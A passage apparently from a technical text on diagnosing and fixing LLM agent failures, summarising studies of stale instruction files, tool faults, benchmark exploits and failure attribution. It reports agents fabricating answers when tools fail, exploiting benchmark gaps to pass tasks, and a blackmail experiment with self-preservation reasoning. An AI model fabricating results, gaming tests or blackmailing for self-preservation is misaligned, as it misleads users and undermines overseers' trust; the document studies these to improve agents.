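A prompt rule can cause a failure. Coding agents read instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, at the start of every session, and a line that was right when a developer wrote it can become wrong when the project changes. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three outdated lines from active open-source projects: a test command, the location of a piece of code, and a procedure for adding a component. Each line named a file or folder that had since moved. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked on 22 small bugs with the line unchanged, with it corrected, and with it deleted, for a total of 732 runs. The table counts the runs in which the agent used the old path.

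| Outdated line | Left as it was | Corrected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

No agent used the old path in any of the 244 runs where one line of the prompt had been corrected. Deleting the line was less effective. In the procedure tasks, agents sometimes guessed the old folder from how the rest of the code was organised, but only when the bug report was vague about where the fault was.

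Deleting the test command also meant that Sonnet 5.5 had to work out how to run the tests, which took extra tool calls. It typically made 7.8 calls with no command, 7.8 with the outdated one and 5.8 with the correct one. The finding that the outdated command led to extra calls is exploratory, and it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons that Mehtiyev and colleagues made.

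Testing only the final result would have missed nearly all of this, because the agents fixed the bug in almost every run, whatever the file contained. In 19 of Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the outdated test command, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests. The agent had passed the command's output through a second program, which finished normally, so the harness recorded the check as a success. Agents usually found the right folder within a few calls, but none corrected the instruction file. The outdated code location had no effect because no task needed it, so these three lines can't show how often outdated instructions matter in general.

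### Old failures replayed without their fixes

An accurate rule may stop making a difference when the model improves. To replay the five old failures described earlier, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 two copies of his project for each failure, one from just before the fix and one with only the fix added. The table shows the number of runs in which each failure occurred.

| Old failure | Fix | Without the fix | With the fix |
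|---|---|---|---|
| Left outdated counts in the documentation | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 (one run declined) |
| Quoted a decision that a later entry had reversed | Prompt rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Used a forbidden dash in a letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiped unsaved notes with a destructive command | Block on the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimated how long a task would take | Prompt rule | All declined | All declined |

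Only the reversed-decision case tests whether Sonnet 5.5 still needs a prompt rule. The agent read the latest entry first in all six runs, so the rule made no difference in those runs. In the forbidden-dash case, both copies kept a written ban in the prompt, and only the automatic check differed. The agent never tried the destructive command, so the block on it was never triggered.

The time estimates produced no result because of a different prompt rule. The agent read the real date, mistook old project deadlines for imminent ones, and obeyed the rule to put off inessential work when a deadline was close. The rule's author hadn't foreseen this situation.

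Runs with two older models add a little evidence on rules and checks. Sonnet 4.5 overestimated the time in two of three runs without the rule about estimates and in two of three with it. Sonnet 5 drafted one letter with the forbidden dash while the automatic check was active. The check rejected the letter, and the agent corrected it.

Three clean runs are compatible with a high failure rate. If the failure occurs with probability $p$ in each run, then $n$ independent runs all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of $n$ clean runs is

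$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

When no failures are seen in three runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 63%. For the 16 replies without praise in Cho's test, the limit is 17% if replies in the same session are treated as independent. The clearest result in the replay was three failures in three runs without the check and none in two runs with it. Even that result would arise one time in ten if the check had no effect.

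More runs would narrow these ranges but not remove the other limits of a single-author case study. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi chose the failures, wrote most of the fixes and settled the doubtful classifications in his records. The original failures also happened with models other than Sonnet 5.5. A failure that didn't return in the replay may have disappeared because Sonnet 5.5 is better, or because the replay left out whatever had triggered it. Case studies like these can show that a rule may backfire or become unnecessary, but not how often either happens.

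### Tool faults that the agent can and can't see

Tool faults allow a cleaner test of a fix, because an experimenter can reproduce them exactly. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a program that records an agent's run with all its tool results, then repeats the run with one result changed. The developer can add a fix and rerun the agent with the same fault. Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 12 types of fault, with ten scenarios for each type. The best agent, built on DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 105 of the 120 scenarios, and the weakest, built on Llama 3.3 70B, passed 77.

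Several fixes were then tested on the weakest agent. Calling a tool again after a timeout raised its success on timeouts from 3 scenarios in 10 to all 10. In scenarios with outdated data, it passed only 3 or 4 in 10, whichever fix was active. A retry starts when the harness detects an error, and outdated data doesn't produce one. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the figure from the 2011 census, with the year attached. Three of the five agents reported that figure as current.

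For outdated data, Mazumder and Lia suggest having the harness check dates or having the developer state how recent a source must be. Retries worked because the simulated timeout affected only one call, so the next call returned the real result. Retrying wouldn't help with a service that stayed down. With only ten scenarios per fault, moderate differences between fixes could easily be due to chance, though chance is an unlikely explanation for a rise from 3 to 10.

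The effect of a prompt rule about honesty also depended on whether the fault was visible. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and made tools fail in nine ways. Across 2,100 runs, the agents answered correctly in 45.6%, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and fabricated an answer in 17.3%, meaning they stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact.

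Agents fabricated answers much more often when a tool returned only part of the data and no error (38.3% of runs) than when the system denied access to a file (15.3%). When denied access, they mostly admitted that they couldn't get the data. To rule out other differences between the faults, the researchers kept the tool and the moment of failure the same and changed only the content of the result. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the result was misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it was an explicit refusal.

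They then added a short instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, with almost no loss of correct answers. It fell from 15% to 6% when access was denied, but rose from 38% to 40% when the data was partial. An agent that hasn't noticed missing rows won't report them, and as far as it can tell, it is obeying the rule. The shop's refund agent had the same problem when it checked a date that it mistook for the purchase date.

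Kaynar and colleagues also tried a monitor that used code to compare the agent's answer with the tool results and sent the agent a correction if they disagreed. A stronger language model watched for other mistakes. Together, these raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication to 10.8%. With the code checks alone, 54.7% of answers were correct and fabrication was 13.4%, so the code checks produced most of the gain in correct answers.

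Even so, the full monitor reduced fabrication on partial data only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the code checks alone didn't reduce it at all. If the agent receives half the rows of a table and computes a total, that total agrees with the rows it received. A check enforced in code is more dependable than an instruction, but it still needs access to the information the agent lacks.

### Limits on what an agent can reach

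In the same experiments, a permission limit worked but also reduced the number of correct answers. In the standard set-up, agents that met a locked file could not change its permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that limit on 24 tasks, the correct answers of the agent built on DeepSeek-V4 rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Those of the weakest agent, built on Llama 3.1 8B, rose only from zero to 4.2%. The limit had stopped the DeepSeek-V4 agent from unlocking files that it could otherwise unlock itself. Such a limit blocks a useful repair if a faulty installation locked the file, but it prevents unwanted behaviour if an administrator locked the file on purpose.

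Limits in code also caught risky commands in everyday work. In 74 recorded sessions, a filter written by Hassanzadeh Aliabadi blocked 13 of 19 commands that delete folders and their contents, and all four attempts to overwrite a project's shared history. Because the filter matched a command's text rather than its effect, it missed a destructive command that contained an extra option and blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also cites ContextCov, a system that turns written instructions into automatic checks, which raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

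A restriction can work as designed and still leave another way to the same outcome. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in benchmarks, where an agent can pass a task by finding information that the task should have kept from it. The researchers audited 3,810 passing runs with automatic scans and language models as judges, then repaired the tasks in three case studies.

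Luo and colleagues usually checked a repair first by replaying the recorded run that had exploited the task. A repair could pass this check while the protected information remained reachable by another route, because a replay, like a rerun of an agent's original test, covers only what somebody has already seen. They therefore ran new attempts on the repaired tasks and judged them by the original standard. With the final repairs in place, no attempt reached the protected information, and the judges found every passing attempt legitimate. Three cases are too few to show how often blocking one route leaves another open, but they show that restricting the information itself can succeed.

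How strong a restriction needs to be also depends on the model. On one set of programming tasks, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. It was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The set-ups differed, so the models may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model may often use a gap that its predecessor never used, so a test on the older model might not have included a serious attempt to get around the restriction.

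Audits of this kind need someone to decide whether a pass was legitimate. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on that question in 34. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark from October 2025 that Luo and colleagues discuss, avoids the problem by using tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. An agent that follows the specification has to fail, so any pass means that it exploited the tests. Such tasks are therefore well suited to comparing a stricter prompt with restricted access to the tests.

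A restriction also has to leave agents able to solve the task legitimately. Luo and colleagues check that the reference solution still passes after a repair. If the repair blocks the exploit but no new attempt passes legitimately, they don't consider the task ready for use. They also cite a system in which one agent looks for exploits, another changes the tests to reject them, and a third confirms that honest solutions still pass. On the KernelBench benchmark, this system cut the success rate of attacks from 62% to 0%.

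## How is the cause of an agent's failure found?

A failed trajectory usually shows what went wrong more clearly than why. In the refund incident, the payment is the obvious mistake, but the fault lies in what the lookup tool returned earlier. To trace a failure to its cause, a developer reproduces it and finds the earliest step that went wrong. The developer then lists possible causes of that step, works out what each one predicts, and tests the predictions with counterfactual reruns. Each rerun repeats the run with one element changed to see whether the outcome changes.

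Failure attribution is the search for the step and the component responsible for a failure. Most experiments on it use multi-agent systems, in which several LLM agents with different roles work on one task. For example, a planning agent, or orchestrator, might send instructions to one agent that browses the web and another that writes code. The same methods work for a single agent if we treat its planning and tool use as separate components.

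### Reproducing the failure

Because an agent's runs vary, giving it the same input may not reproduce the failure. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran three multi-agent frameworks on 200 web tasks and kept the 536 runs that failed. When they reran the failed tasks from the start, the same failure returned in 68.0% of reruns. It returned in all three reruns in only 41.4% of cases, even at a temperature of 0.

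The other reruns, which repeated the whole task, succeeded in at most 6.9% of cases within three attempts, even when the system received criticism of its failed answer. These successes may have come from chance rather than from a correction.

Luan and colleagues reduce the role of chance with a program called SymTrace, which replays the run up to a chosen step. During the original run, SymTrace records every request to a model or tool and its reply. In the replay, the agent system starts from the beginning, but SymTrace intercepts each request, checks that it matches the recorded one, and returns the recorded reply, so both runs share the same history up to the chosen step. At that step, SymTrace stops intercepting, the developer's change takes effect, and the models and tools run live from there.

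Replay raised the share of runs with the same failure to 80.8%, and the share of cases in which all three runs showed it to 52.4%. It doesn't reach 100% because the rest of the run is still live. It also works only if the developer can restore the outside world to its earlier state. In the shop, the developer would need a copy of the database in which nobody has refunded the lamp yet. (The same recordings can later serve as regression tests.)

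### Two definitions of the decisive step

A failed run often contains several mistakes, some of them harmless because the agent corrects them later. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if trajectory $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the trajectory that results when a correct action replaces the mistake at step $t$ and all earlier steps stay the same. For a failed trajectory, the decisive step is the earliest one that satisfies this condition:

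$$t_1^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}.$$

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point of no return, the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. If $\tau_{\le t}$ is the run up to and including step $t$, and $\mathcal{C}(\tau_{\le t})$ is the set of ways it could continue, then

$$t_2^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau_{\le t} \oplus c) = 1 \ \text{ for every } c \in \mathcal{C}(\tau_{\le t})\,\},$$

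where $\oplus$ joins the two parts of the run.

The two definitions can pick different steps in the same run. Suppose the shop splits its refunds between two agents, and a customer is entitled to return a lamp that cost £40:

1. The service agent looks up the order and sees the price of £40.
2. The service agent drafts a refund of £400.
3. The checking agent, whose job is to compare drafts with orders, approves the draft.
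4. The harness automatically pays whatever the checking agent has approved.

Under the first definition, the decisive step is step 2, because a draft of £40 would have led to the right payment. Under the second, it is step 3, because the checking agent could still have rejected the draft after step 2, but nothing could stop the payment once it had approved the draft. The two definitions therefore attribute the failure to different agents. Chen and colleagues deliberately attribute a failure to a component that misses an error it had the explicit job of catching. Their definition suits a developer who wants to know which safeguard failed, while that of Zhang and colleagues suits one who wants to know where the error entered.

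Correcting step 3 would also have saved the run, so two steps satisfy the condition in the first definition. Zhang and colleagues choose the earlier one by convention. In other runs, a single correction may not be enough. If the service agent had also entered the wrong customer's account, correcting the amount alone would still send the money to the wrong person. Zhang and colleagues assume that later actions become correct after a correction, which would make the amount a decisive error. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, let the agent continue the run after the correction. If it then enters the wrong account again, neither mistake is decisive on its own.

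Both definitions also assume that a run continued from a given step always ends the same way, although an agent's runs vary. Suppose the checking agent catches 90% of wrong drafts. The mistake at step 2 then lowers the chance of a correct payment from almost 100% to 90%, and the approval at step 3 lowers it from 90% to zero. A developer can estimate the success rate after each step by replaying the run up to that step and letting it continue several times. These rates are more useful than naming a single step as the cause when several steps contributed to the failure.

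People find these judgements hard too. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 failures that Zhang and colleagues collected, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of these cases in *DoVer* and found the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine of the 14, the system had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. Five involved poor coordination between agents, as when an orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one. In seven, Ma and colleagues saw no clear error at the labelled step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) responds to this problem with a benchmark that accepts several failure-inducing steps in one run.

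### Asking a language model to read the log

Because labelling takes so long, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model could do it. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer questions requiring web searches and other tools. They compared three methods, mainly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names the responsible agent and the decisive step.
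- **Step by step:** the model reads the log one step at a time, decides whether the latest step contains a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then divides that half again, and continues until one step remains.

The table shows how often each method agreed with the human labels. The figures are averages over two groups of systems, with and without the correct answer to the task.

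| Method | Responsible agent | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Having the model read the whole log at once worked best for identifying the agent at fault, probably because the model could compare what all the agents did. But this method did worse than guessing at finding the decisive step, which Zhang and colleagues say is because models struggle to locate one detail in a long text. The step-by-step method keeps the model's attention on a single step, but it can stop at an error that an agent later corrects. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, the three methods almost never found the decisive step.

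The results were more useful in aggregate than individually. In the logs from Magentic-One, a system with a fixed team of agents, all three methods attributed the most failures to the web-browsing agent, matching the human labels. A developer with a hundred failures could use such counts to decide which component to examine first, even if many individual verdicts are wrong.

Some of the poor accuracy came from the prompt and the labels. When Ma and colleagues added step numbers to the log and a short reminder of the instructions the human experts had followed, GPT-4o's accuracy in finding the labelled step rose from 6% to 24% on the Magentic-One logs, with the correct answers supplied. Among the cases they reviewed, GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of those with a clear label and 7% of those with an uncertain one. Low scores on this benchmark therefore partly reflect disagreement about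 which step caused the failure.

### What the model needs to see

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote, but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from such a log. In the refund incident, for example, the agent's claim that the order is within the 30-day limit looks like an arithmetic mistake if the developer sees only the agent's outputs. With the inputs, the developer can see that the agent received a date from 10 days ago. The developer can then learn from the lookup tool's description that this is a shipping date and that the tool never returns a purchase date.

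Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three systems, including SWE-Agent, a single agent that writes software. They recorded the input to every step and details of the system, such as its prompts, tools and code. A GPT-4o agent could look up any part of the record before identifying what caused the failure. The table shows how its accuracy changed when they withheld some of this information.

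| Information available | Responsible component | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system details | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and system details | 66% | 30% |

The paper's headline 76% improvement is the relative gain in finding the step, from 17% to 30%. Inputs and system details together added 13 percentage points, more than the sum of what each added alone. One explanation is that a reader often needs both to recognise a mistake, because the inputs show what a component received and the system details show what it was supposed to do with it.

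Even with everything available, the agent missed the labelled step in about 70% of cases. Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One, where accuracy was 8% for decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52% in the last third. An error in the opening plan may have no visible effect until much later, when many other steps also look wrong.

Chen and colleagues also let the agent test its suspicions. It proposed up to three candidate steps, replayed the run to each one, guided the model away from the suspected mistake, and checked the next three steps for improvement. This raised accuracy in finding the step from 30.3% to 33.3%. They chose a short window because many tasks eventually failed even after a helpful correction, and because random variation builds up over longer stretches. The test can therefore show that a step was locally wrong, but not that correcting it would have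 made the task succeed.

### Tracing how an error spreads

Another way to find an early mistake is to work backwards from the visible failure. EMFA, a method by Liao and colleagues, finds the step where the failure becomes visible and traces which earlier steps supplied the information used there. A model then reads those steps in order and marks where an error enters, carries over, changes or disappears. EMFA separately looks for loops in which agents repeat the same fruitless action, since these may not involve false information. The process produces up to four candidates, and the model picks the one that, if corrected, would most likely have prevented the failure.

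On Who&When, without being given the correct answers, EMFA found the decisive step in 50.0% of the shorter logs, which came from automatically generated systems, and in 32.8% of the Magentic-One logs. The best earlier method had reached 45.6% and 29.3%. There are only 58 Magentic-One logs, so the gain there is about two more logs. In EMFA's "counterfactual verification", a model predicts what would have happened if a step had been different, and nothing is rerun. This is a sensible way to rank candidate steps, but it can't confirm that any of them caused the failure.

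Newer models still often miss the faulty step. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, gave the logs of a different benchmark directly to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which found the faulty step in 32.7% of cases, and Gemini-3.1-Flash, which found it in 23.3%. Their method, a specialised model trained on labelled failures, reached 63.3%. Training evidently helps when similar labelled failures exist, but a developer with a new agent may not have any. None of these studies used the strongest models of autumn 2026 to read the logs, and those might do better.

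### Comparing a failed run with a successful one

A log of a single failure contains many odd steps, and a successful run of the same task can show which of them are harmless. In *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) tested this on CUGA, a multi-agent system from IBM. They ran it with three models on 24 tasks in AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. On 13 tasks, at least one model succeeded and at least one failed, which gave 26 pairs of a successful and a failed run. One diagnostic tool used only the failed run, another used both runs, and each relied on GPT-4o to name the cause.

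The researchers read the explanations and judged those from the comparison better in 12 pairs, similar in 14 and worse in none. In one task, the system had to work out how many days of a music subscription remained. The explanation from the tool that used only the failed run was that the agent that writes the final answer had not combined the results properly. The comparison found that another agent had rounded the number of days incorrectly.

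The experiment is small, the pairs overlap because several come from the same task, and the researchers judged by their own reading which explanation was better. The successful run also came from a different model, so the two runs may differ in many ways unrelated to the failure. A developer could instead compare a failed and a successful run of the same agent on the same input. If the agent always fails on that input, the developer can use the most similar input on which it succeeds. For the refund agent, that could be a lamp bought and shipped 10 days ago, for which the lookup tool returns the same date.

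### The agent's own explanation

A developer can also ask the agent why it acted as it did, or read the reasoning it wrote before acting. If asked about the lamp, the refund agent would probably answer that the order was within the 30-day limit. That might accurately describe its reasoning, but it doesn't reveal the cause, because the agent has no information showing that the date is wrong. In other cases the stated reason may not have influenced the action at all. When a model explains an action afterwards, it generates new text from the record of the run, and that explanation can be plausible without matching the process that produced the action.

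*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's stated reasons affect what it does, using scenarios like those in Anthropic's blackmail experiment. The models' reasoning sometimes included sentences about self-preservation, which look like an obvious motive. To measure the effect of part of the reasoning, Macar and colleagues kept the text up to a chosen point and generated the rest many times. The self-preservation sentences had little effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone.

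Written reasoning can still influence actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the model had chosen a different action. When the transplanted text covered about 90% of the original reasoning, the model's preferred action matched that reasoning in 68.9% of 396 mismatched pairs. Long stretches of reasoning can therefore steer a model even if one sentence in them has little effect. A stated reason is an easy source of hypotheses about a failure's cause, but these need the same testing as any others. Macar and colleagues also found that sentences written by the experimenter and inserted into the reasoning had small and unstable effects. A better test is therefore to let the model generate many continuations and compare those that contain the reason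 with those that don't.

### Competing causes and their predictions

A suspicious step usually has several possible causes. The refund agent might ignore the 30-day limit altogether. It might apply the limit in general but make an exception when the shop has lost a parcel. Or it might apply the limit correctly to the only date it has. The table shows what should happen under each cause if the developer replays the run with one or two changes.

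| Change in the rerun | Agent ignores the limit | Agent makes an exception for lost parcels | Agent never sees the purchase date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the lost parcel from the customer's message | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Add the purchase date to the lookup result | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Make both changes | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |

The developer learns nothing from the first change, removing the lost parcel, because the agent would pay whichever cause is right. It would have no reason to make an exception, but it would still see a date from 10 days ago. If the agent stops paying when the purchase date is added, the missing date was the cause. If it still pays, the developer can make both changes to see whether it ignores the limit or makes an exception, since it would keep paying only if it ignores the limit. The developer has to run each test several times and compare how often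 the agent pays.

Working out such predictions seems to be the hardest part for language models. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a diagnostic task with a known answer. Each simulated organism had three observable traits and 20 invented genes that influenced one another. One hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, had pushed at least one trait out of its healthy range. A model could raise, lower or block genes and observe the traits. It had to name the fault before proposing an intervention to restore the traits.

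Every model restored the traits more often than it identified the fault, although for the weakest models the difference was within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet 35%. A model can restore the traits without identifying the fault because changing a gene further along the chain of influence can compensate for a fault that is still there, much as a symptom fix does in an agent.

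In 53 of the 60 organisms in the full study, the permitted experiments were enough to identify the fault. In some organisms, other faults also fitted the symptoms at first, but experiments could tell them apart. Agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions with these organisms, yet they diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of those sessions. The same model did about as well in sessions with many experiments as in sessions with few.

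Gogleva and colleagues then gave the models complete records of experiments and two candidate faults. When they also told the models what result each fault would produce in each experiment, the models chose the right fault in 88% to 100% of cases. Without those predictions, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The models could reliably find the decisive experiment in a long record only when given the predicted results.

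The models also did poorly when both faults would produce almost the same outcome. They correctly answered that the result could not distinguish the faults in only 30% to 53% of cases, and mostly chose one fault in the rest. In the refund case, the equivalent mistake would be to remove the lost parcel from the customer's message, see the agent pay, and conclude that it ignores the limit. A developer who asks a model to diagnose an agent could reduce this risk by writing down the outcome expected under each fault, as in the table, before running any tests.

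### Counterfactual reruns in both directions

Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, tests suspected causes of a failed run by correcting them and rerunning. It divides the log into separate attempts at the task, uses a model to suggest a mistake in each, and writes a correction to the orchestrator's plan or to its instructions to another agent. It then restores the run to the point being corrected and continues with the correction in place. Success supports the suspected cause, while failure counts against it if the system followed the correction.

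DoVer turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. It confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of its hypotheses, depending on task difficulty. Ma and colleagues also found that several different corrections could each rescue the same run. A successful rerun therefore shows that a change was enough to avoid the failure, but other changes might also have worked, and the change may only have compensated for the real cause.

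If the developer adds a message telling the refund agent that the lamp is too old and the refund must be refused, the agent will probably refuse under all three explanations, so the rerun doesn't test any of them. If the developer adds only the purchase date, the agent has the new information but still has to make the decision, so the result depends on which explanation is right.

Luan and colleagues also tried correcting failed runs at a suspected step. They replayed each run up to that step and added evidence of what had gone wrong, such as the constraint the agent had broken. One such correction rescued 20.2% of the 536 failures, almost three times as many as the best method that reran the whole task. The other runs still failed, possibly because the suspected step was wrong, the correction was poor, or the place where an error appears isn't always the best place to intervene.

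A second test, in the opposite direction, gives stronger evidence. In the gene experiments, agents that never changed the faulty gene or signal never diagnosed it correctly. Those that changed it in only one direction, for example by blocking it, were right in 4% of sessions, while those that pushed it both up and down were right in 71%. The pattern held for all seven models. Gogleva and colleagues point out that agents that already suspect the right gene are more likely to test it thoroughly, so the pattern doesn't prove that testing in both directions caused the better diagnoses.

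Testing in both directions is still useful. A failure may disappear when the suspected cause is removed from a failed run, but many unrelated changes can have the same effect. Adding the suspected cause to a successful run shows whether it can produce the failure, and few unrelated changes would produce the same wrong action for the same reason.

In the first test of the refund agent, the developer adds the purchase date to the lookup result for the lamp, which should stop the agent from paying. The second test starts from a run in which the agent correctly refuses to refund an order sold and shipped 45 days ago. The developer replays that run and changes only the date in the lookup result, to 10 days ago, as if the shop had sent a replacement. If the agent now pays, the wrong date is enough to cause the failure even when no customer mentions a lost parcel.

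## Where should the fix be made once the cause is known?

In the refund incident, the fix follows directly from the cause. The lookup tool doesn't return the purchase date, so the developer adds it to the results. Many other causes can be fixed in several ways. A developer who has traced a failure to one component can rewrite its instructions, show it examples, give it a stronger model or check its output in code. Some of these changes have no effect, and some make the agent worse. The developer can instead change an earlier component so that the faulty one receives better input.

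### The right component and a harmful fix

In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) describe an agent that got worse when they tried to fix its weakest component. The agent handles each customer request with four language model calls. A rewriter restates the request, a planner works out what the customer wants, a router chooses a tool and its arguments, and a response generator writes the reply. Yoon and Kim tested the agent on the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, using three models in turn: GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Scout, all now more than a year old.

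To find the weakest component, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a reference output for each one. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored how far the component's real output fell short of the reference, from 0 to 0.99. If $s_i$ is the score of component $i$, the failure index of a run is

$$F = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} \ln(1 - s_i),$$

so a lower index is better. Yoon and Kim then replaced one component's output with its reference output, reran the components after it, and measured how much the index fell. Over 500 requests with GPT-4o mini, it fell by 1.02 for the router, 0.82 for the planner, 0.59 for the response generator and 0.36 for the rewriter. The router also came first with the other two models, and on a small set of airline requests.

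The repair added five corrections to a component's prompt, each showing an input, the component's wrong output and the reference output. The corrections came from the worst mistakes on the 500 requests. The agent was then tested on new requests, 111 for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout and 49 for Qwen3-32B. The table shows how the failure index changed.

| Model | Index before | Corrections in the rewriter | Corrections in the router |
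|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.69 | −0.19 | +0.24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.53 | −0.66 | +0.68 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.60 | −0.40 | −0.01 |

Corrections in the router, the component with the most influence on failures, made two of the three agents worse. The difference between the two columns is statistically significant for those two agents but not for Llama 4 Scout. The improvement from correcting the rewriter is not significant for any of the three after adjusting for the number of comparisons. The evidence that the router was a bad place for these corrections is therefore stronger than the evidence that the rewriter was a good one.

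Two other changes to the router made almost no difference. When GPT-5 rewrote the router's instructions, the index of the GPT-4o mini agent fell by only 0.01, and giving the router a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also neutral. Replacing the router's output with the reference output lowered the index by 2.01, far more than any other change. Part of that drop is automatic, because the index includes the router's own score, which should be close to zero when its output is the reference. The diagnosis still seems to have been right, in that better output from the router would have helped, but the corrections, the new instructions and the stronger model all failed to produce it.

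Yoon and Kim explain the harm with what they call a linguistic contract, in which later components adapt to the typical errors of earlier ones, so correcting those errors disrupts the later components. They tried to measure this adaptation before making any repair. For each request, they supplied reference outputs for everything before the router, then compared a rerun in which the router processed this better input with one in which it kept its old output. They counted a request as a sign of adaptation if the index was more than 0.05 lower when the router ran again. This happened in 98.2% of requests for GPT-4o mini, 96.0% for Qwen3-32B and 0% for Llama 4 Scout. The corrections harmed only the GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-32B agents.

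That pattern fits the explanation, but three agents are too few to establish it, and Yoon and Kim call the support preliminary. The measure is also indirect, because it shows that the router does better when its input improves, not that a later component depends on the router's mistakes.

A simpler explanation is that the corrections made the router worse. With GPT-4o mini, the share of requests for which the agent chose the reference tool fell from 37.8% to 33.3%, and with Qwen3-32B it fell from 44.9% to 24.5%. The router makes that choice before the response generator runs, so no later component could have caused the drop. The corrections may have been unsuitable. GPT-4o mini had chosen the reference tool for 97.6% of the requests that supplied the corrections, so those requests were very different from the test requests. The Qwen3-32B agent also received corrections of GPT-4o mini's mistakes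 instead of its own.

The experiment gives developers a reason to test each possible fix on new cases, even when they are sure of the cause, but not a reason to avoid changing the component where a failure starts. Yoon and Kim scored only the agent's first action on each request, so the effect over a whole conversation is unknown.

### HarnessFix: from a failed run to an accepted patch

Chen, Wang and colleagues built HarnessFix to choose and test repairs systematically. It leaves the model alone and edits only the harness. LLM agents carry out the work in six steps:

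1. One agent turns the raw log into a list of steps and notes the purpose of each step, whether it succeeded and what it changed in the outside world. It links steps that pass information to each other, records why the harness moved from one step to the next, and connects these links to the code, prompts and tool descriptions behind them.
2. A diagnosis agent works backwards from the failed result, picks the responsible steps and names the harness layers involved.
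3. The same agent merges diagnoses that share a cause into a flaw record, because a single failed run may be an accident.
4. A repair agent matches the flaw record to repair operators, which are general kinds of repair such as checking a tool's arguments or limiting retries. Chen, Wang and colleagues drew up the list from the repairs they had found in 30 open-source agents.
5. The repair agent writes a specification that lists the files it may change, the files it may not, and the behaviour that must hold afterwards. It then writes a patch within those limits.
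6. A validation agent checks the patch against the specification and runs the patched harness on tasks that played no part in the repair. It accepts the patch only if the flaw becomes less common and the harness fails no more than a set number of tasks that it used to pass.

HarnessFix also keeps a record of rejected patches and the reasons for rejecting them, so that later attempts don't repeat them.

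The AppWorld payment failure described earlier shows how these steps fit together. The agent left out the recipient's email address, and the harness hid the resulting error. HarnessFix linked the documentation the agent had read to the request it then wrote, which made the missing address visible. It also recorded that the request had changed nothing in the payment app. The flaw record described a general fault, in which the harness accepts a task as complete although the expected effect never happened.

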